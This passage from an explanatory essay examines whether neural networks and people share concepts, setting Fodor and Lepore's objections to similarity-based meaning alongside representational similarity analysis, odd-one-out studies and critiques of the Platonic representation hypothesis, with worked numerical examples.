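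The example is effective against treating one space as part of another, which is how Fodor and Lepore read Churchland, but less effective against correlating distances. The extra axis would move rocks away from other lifeless things, which would lower the correlation. Fodor and Lepore could then ask how low it can go before the two people no longer share a concept, and Laakso and Cottrell give no cut-off.

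Fodor and Lepore also argue that similarity of meaning can't replace sameness of meaning. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only in a coma. Nor does similarity carry over reliably from parts to wholes. The meaning of "cat" resembles part of the meaning of "the leopard is on the mat", because cats and leopards are both felines. Part of the leopard sentence's meaning resembles part of the meaning of "the explosion caused a lot of damage", because leopards and explosions are both dangerous. But no part of the explosion sentence's meaning resembles the meaning of "cat".

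This chain switches halfway through from similarity in being feline to similarity in being dangerous. Distances in a single space don't allow that switch. If cat is within 1 unit of leopard and leopard is within 1 unit of explosion, then cat is within 2 units of explosion. Small differences can also stay small when parts combine. In Smolensky's tensor products, slightly changing the dog's pattern changes the pattern for "the dog chases the cat" only slightly, in proportion. The point about Nixon is harder to answer, because a claim can be close to the truth and still be false.

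The distances don't determine what the patterns are about, either. The distances between puppy, adult dog, kitten and adult cat in the four-unit code could equally be those between new and old cars and trucks. Laakso and Cottrell avoid confusion by labelling each point with the stimulus that produced it, so the link to the world comes from the labels. Fodor and Lepore report that Churchland now relies on causal links to give the axes their meaning. They ask why the concept of a dog couldn't get its meaning from a causal link to dogs, without any axes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related criticism that recent similarity measures can't settle whether a state represents dogs or dogs-or-foxes. Clark's account of content has the same problem.

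Francisco Calvo Garzón raised a further difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers deep. Two people know very different things about their grandmothers, such as their names, ages and characters. If everything a person knows helps determine their pattern for "grandmother", the two people's patterns will have very different neighbours, even though both fully understand the word.

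### Four objects and their six pairs

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, also compares systems through the relations between their responses. Researchers calculate how much a system's responses to each pair of stimuli differ and enter the results in a table, as the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit explains. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* points out that such a table ignores the roles of individual neurons, so researchers can use it to compare one animal's brain with another's or with a layer of a network.

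Suppose people rate, from 0 to 10, how different a dog, a cat, a car and a truck are from one another. A network with two units represents the dog as (0, 0), the cat as (0, 3), the car as (4, 0) and the truck as (4, 3). A much cruder system responds only to the background of each photograph, which is grass for the animals and road for the vehicles.

| Pair | People's rating | Distance in the network | Background only |
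|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Dog, car | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Dog, truck | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Cat, car | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Cat, truck | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Car, truck | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The average rating is 7 and the average distance in the network is 4. For each pair, subtract these averages and multiply the two results. The products add up to 12. The squared differences from the average add up to 50 for people and 4 for the network, so the correlation is

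r = 12 / √(50 × 4) ≈ 0.85

All of this agreement comes from the split between animals and vehicles. For the four pairs that combine an animal with a vehicle, the correlation between people and the network is exactly 0. A high score can therefore reflect agreement only about broad categories.

The background system has an even higher correlation, 0.98, although it has no information about animals or vehicles and can't tell a dog from a cat. The network that matched a monkey's brain by tracking small patches of pixels is a real example of this. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that studies comparing networks with primate vision may contradict each other because researchers wrongly infer similar mechanisms from similarity. A researcher could show that the background system relies on backgrounds by photographing the dog on a road and the car on grass.

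### Picking the odd one out

When people rate how alike two things are from 0 to 10, they have to decide in what respect to compare them. Another method is to show people three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. The choice shows which two a person finds most alike, and the third picture provides a context for comparing them.

In 2020, the psychologist Martin Hebart and colleagues published a study of such choices for 1,854 kinds of object. There are more than a billion ways to choose three of them, and Hebart's participants judged about 1.46 million. The researchers then looked for a short list of numbers for each object, none of them negative, that would predict the choices. The similarity of objects *i* and *j* is

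s_ij = Σ_d x_id x_jd

where x_id is the value of object *i* on dimension *d*. The chance that people pick *i* and *j* as the most similar pair, leaving *k* as the odd one out, is

P = e^(s_ij) / (e^(s_ij) + e^(s_ik) + e^(s_jk))

In an invented example with one dimension for animals and one for flying, a dog is (1.5, 0), a robin (1.5, 1) and an airplane (0, 1.5). The similarities are 2.25 for dog and robin, 1.5 for robin and airplane, and 0 for dog and airplane. The formula predicts that people will reject the airplane 63% of the time, the dog 30% and the robin 7%. A robin can resemble a dog in one respect and an airplane in another, so the model incorporates Fodor and Lepore's point about respects.

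Hebart and colleagues predicted about 65% of new choices using only 49 dimensions. Guessing would give 33%, and disagreement among people set a limit of about 67%. Many of the dimensions are easy to name, such as being an animal, being food, being round or being colourful. They include visible properties as well as categories, so even a person's sense of similarity doesn't consist only of ordinary categories.

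These dimensions describe people's choices and needn't correspond to separate parts of the mind. Rotating the axes would leave every similarity unchanged. Hebart and colleagues got these particular axes because they excluded negative numbers and penalised large ones, much as a sparse autoencoder's penalty favours some directions over others.

Florian Mahner and colleagues (2025) applied the same procedure to the image classifier VGG-16. They used its activation vectors to pick the odd one out in millions of sets of three pictures, then derived about 70 dimensions from the results. Some resembled human dimensions, but most were visual, whereas people's dimensions were mostly about what kind of thing an object is. Several of the network's dimensions looked easy to name, but when the researchers compared them directly with the human ones, they found substantial differences in how they applied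 to pictures.

Changde Du and colleagues (2025) gave the odd-one-out task to language models, including one that could also process pictures. They derived 66 dimensions from 4.7 million answers, and people could interpret most of these dimensions. The objects fell into groups much like those in the human data. The similarities between objects also matched activity in several areas of the human brain that respond to bodies, faces or places.

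Du's team recorded the models' answers, whereas Mahner's team calculated answers from activation vectors. A language model's answers show that it can apply something like the human standard of similarity when asked, but they don't show that its hidden layers contain 66 corresponding directions. Such models were also trained on enormous amounts of text in which people group animals with animals and tools with tools. That is a good way to learn the groups, but it makes the agreement weak evidence that a system would arrive at them without human help.

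### Fitting the network to people

A network might contain the information people use but give it the wrong emphasis. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, tested this with six sets of 120 photographs. More than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs within each set, with ten ratings for each of the 7,140 pairs. The researchers first predicted the ratings from a network's activations as they stood, then gave each unit its own weight:

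s_ij = Σ_k w_k f_ik f_jk

Here f_ik is the activation of unit *k* for picture *i*, and the researchers chose the weights w_k to fit people's ratings. The table shows the share of the variation in the ratings that VGG, the best network, explained.

| Pictures | Unweighted | Weighted, tested on new pictures | Weighted, tested on new pairs | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
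| Cars and other vehicles | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Mixed | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Without weights, the network's similarities lacked much of the structure in people's judgments. People's ratings of animals formed distinct clusters and a sensible family tree. The network's similarities formed neither at first, but adding the weights recovered most of both.

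The two weighted columns differ because each picture belongs to 119 pairs. If the researchers hold back only some pairs, the weights have already been fitted to other pairs that contain the same pictures. For furniture, the score falls from 0.67 to 0.35 when the test pictures are entirely new. That is still higher than the 0.19 without weights, but the improvement is much smaller than when only pairs are held back. Flexibility alone doesn't explain the improvement, since weights fitted to scrambled data explained at most 1% of the variation.

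In the example with four objects, doubling the activation of the first unit raises the correlation with people from 0.85 to 0.98, but the correlation for the four pairs that match an animal with a vehicle stays at 0. The weighting only emphasizes a split the network already had.

Weights fitted to one set of pictures also transferred badly to the others. They explained between 2% and 41% of the variation there, less than the best network explained without any weights. Peterson and colleagues expected this, because each set covers only a small part of what the network can represent. They compare the weights to attention, since people attend to different properties when comparing fruits than when comparing chairs. This is plausible, but it would mean that the researchers, by fitting the weights, make the shift of attention that people make on their own.

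Fitting all six sets together doubled the variation explained, from 30% to 60%. Peterson and colleagues say that fitting five sets also predicted the sixth well, with scores between 0.53 and 0.63. Those scores are puzzling, because leaving out fruits gave 0.63, which is above the reliability of people's own ratings of fruits, and leaving out animals gave 0.53, which is below the network's score with no weights. The scores would make more sense if they were for the five remaining sets.

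Peterson and colleagues found more convincing evidence in a further experiment. They used the similarities to divide new photographs into two, three or four groups, which 2,880 people learned by trial and error. People learned groups based on the weighted network more easily than groups based on the unweighted one, and did much worse with groups based on older, simpler image features. The weighted similarities therefore predict something about how people learn, in addition to the ratings used to fit them.

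Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) retrained networks to judge similarity more as people do. Networks often agreed with people about fine distinctions but missed broad ones, for instance by treating an animal as similar to an object of the same colour. The researchers trained one model to imitate people's odd-one-out choices, used it to label a very large number of further picture sets, and trained other networks on those labels. The retrained networks agreed better with people at several levels, from fine distinctions to broad categories, and did better on other vision tasks, including tasks with unfamiliar kinds of picture.

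In the example with four objects, the network got the broad split right and the details wrong. Real vision networks now seem to have the reverse problem. Colin and colleagues report uniformly high agreement with people on fine distinctions, such as how alike two species of butterfly are, but consistently lower agreement on broad ones, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Among the six vision transformers they studied, those that agreed more with people on broad distinctions also tended to have features that people could locate more accurately.

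Training can give a network broad human categories, but ordinary training on pictures often doesn't. This limits López-Rubio's argument that human categories are in the visual data. They may well be, but a network can learn to tell thousands of things apart without grouping them into broad categories like "animal" as people do.

### Do networks converge on one way of seeing things?

If many differently built networks treated the same things as similar, those similarities would probably reflect something in the world rather than a quirk of one design. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even when some learn from pictures and others from text, because they converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

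Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence comes from the measures. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, runs from 0 to 1. If two layers each have *d* units filled with unrelated random numbers, and a researcher compares them on *n* pictures, the score is roughly

d / (n + d)

With 1,000 pictures, unrelated layers score about 0.09 if they have 100 units and about 0.5 if they have 1,000. Wider networks therefore look more alike even if they have nothing in common.

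Deeper networks have another advantage, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with ten layers each give 100 comparisons. If each comparison has a 1% chance of a misleadingly high score, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one such score is 63%. The chance is lower in practice because neighbouring layers are similar, but it still rises with depth.

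Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reassign one network's activation vectors to different stimuli, recalculate the score many times and count only agreement above what shuffling usually produces. If they searched for the best pair of layers in the real data, they repeat that search in each shuffled version. The example with four objects would fail this test. Of the 24 ways to assign the network's vectors to the objects, 8 match people's ratings as well as the correct one does, so a correlation of 0.85 means very little with so few objects.

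After the correction, the convergence reported with measures of overall structure largely disappeared. Vision and language networks still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Measures based on neighbours are also less prone to inflation, because the overlap expected by chance does not depend on how wide the networks are. If each item has *k* nearest neighbours among *n* items, two unrelated networks share on average a fraction k/(n − 1) of them, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 items. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on local neighbourhoods rather than on a single overall structure.

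Agreement about which concepts are neighbours is a fairly modest finding, because two networks could both place dogs next to wolves and cars next to trucks but disagree about whether dogs are closer to cars or to trees. This fits the evidence that networks match people better on fine distinctions than on broad ones, though Gröger's evidence compares networks with each other rather than with people.

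*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that, among language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with CKA scores of 0.864 and 0.612. A good part of the similarity therefore came from the models' shared design. Trained models also agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, and mainly in the layers that process the input. The study compares this pattern to mammals, whose early visual areas are much alike even though the systems that use vision for planning and movement differ between species. If the comparison is right, two systems can perceive dogs in the same way but use what they perceive very differently.

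Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner (2025) found a more positive result for vision. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different designs and tasks, and measured how well other networks could reproduce each one. The dimensions that many networks shared also matched human brain activity best. A network reduced to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions was almost as similar to the brain as the full network.

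This is good evidence that some ways of representing pictures don't depend on a particular design. But if fewer than ten dimensions produce nearly all the similarity, we can learn almost nothing from a high brain score about the network's many other dimensions, any of which could affect how it classifies a picture.

The choice of measure can determine which network looks most like a brain, as Gröger and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the field as hopelessly full of competing measures. *The topology of representational geometry* (2025) objects to the usual practice of comparing dissimilarities pair by pair. Whether a network arranges the days of the week in a circle, for instance, depends on all seven days together, and a single correlation over the 21 pairs doesn't show it. A similarity that appears under several measures,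 and on pictures chosen to separate the likely explanations, deserves much more trust than one high score.

### Matching similarities and matching concepts

Similarity matters most on Smolensky's view, because he identified concepts with patterns and suggested deriving activation vectors from people's similarity judgments. But he also thought that precise laws apply to units, and codes with the same distances, such as the four-unit and two-unit animal codes, can behave differently when each unit applies its function. A rectifier, which turns negative numbers into 0, leaves the four-unit code unchanged but turns both kitten (0, −1) and adult cat (−1, 0) in the two-unit code into (0, 0), so later layers receive the same input for both. Smolensky also expected the pattern for coffee to change with its surroundings, while most of these studies compare objects one at a time. A closer test of his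 view would check whether a network's patterns for coffee in a cup, in a can and on a tree shift as people's judgments do.

For Clark, judging similarity is one of many skills that make up a concept. A network could match people's answers to every odd-one-out question and still lack the knowledge that dogs need food. Having a concept doesn't strictly require judging similarity as other people do either, since someone who groups whales with fish can still know a great deal about whales and have the concept. Peterson's experiment on learning new groups doesn't change this, because people did the learning and the network only supplied the groups. Du's language models come closer to what Clark asks for, since the same system that picks the odd one out can also answer questions about dogs, but those answers are then better evidence that it has the concept than its similarity judgments are.

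For the classical view, the question is whether the representation of a dog can be part of many thoughts. Distances between single objects can't answer this, but distances between whole scenes can help a little. A network that adds up its patterns for a dog, a cat and chasing will put "the dog chases the cat" at distance 0 from "the cat chases the dog", but people will not. Such a mismatch would be strong evidence against the network, while a match would be much weaker evidence in its favour. A network could store a separate vector for each scene it had met, place all of them at the right distances, and still be unable to represent a new scene such as a dog chasing a horse.
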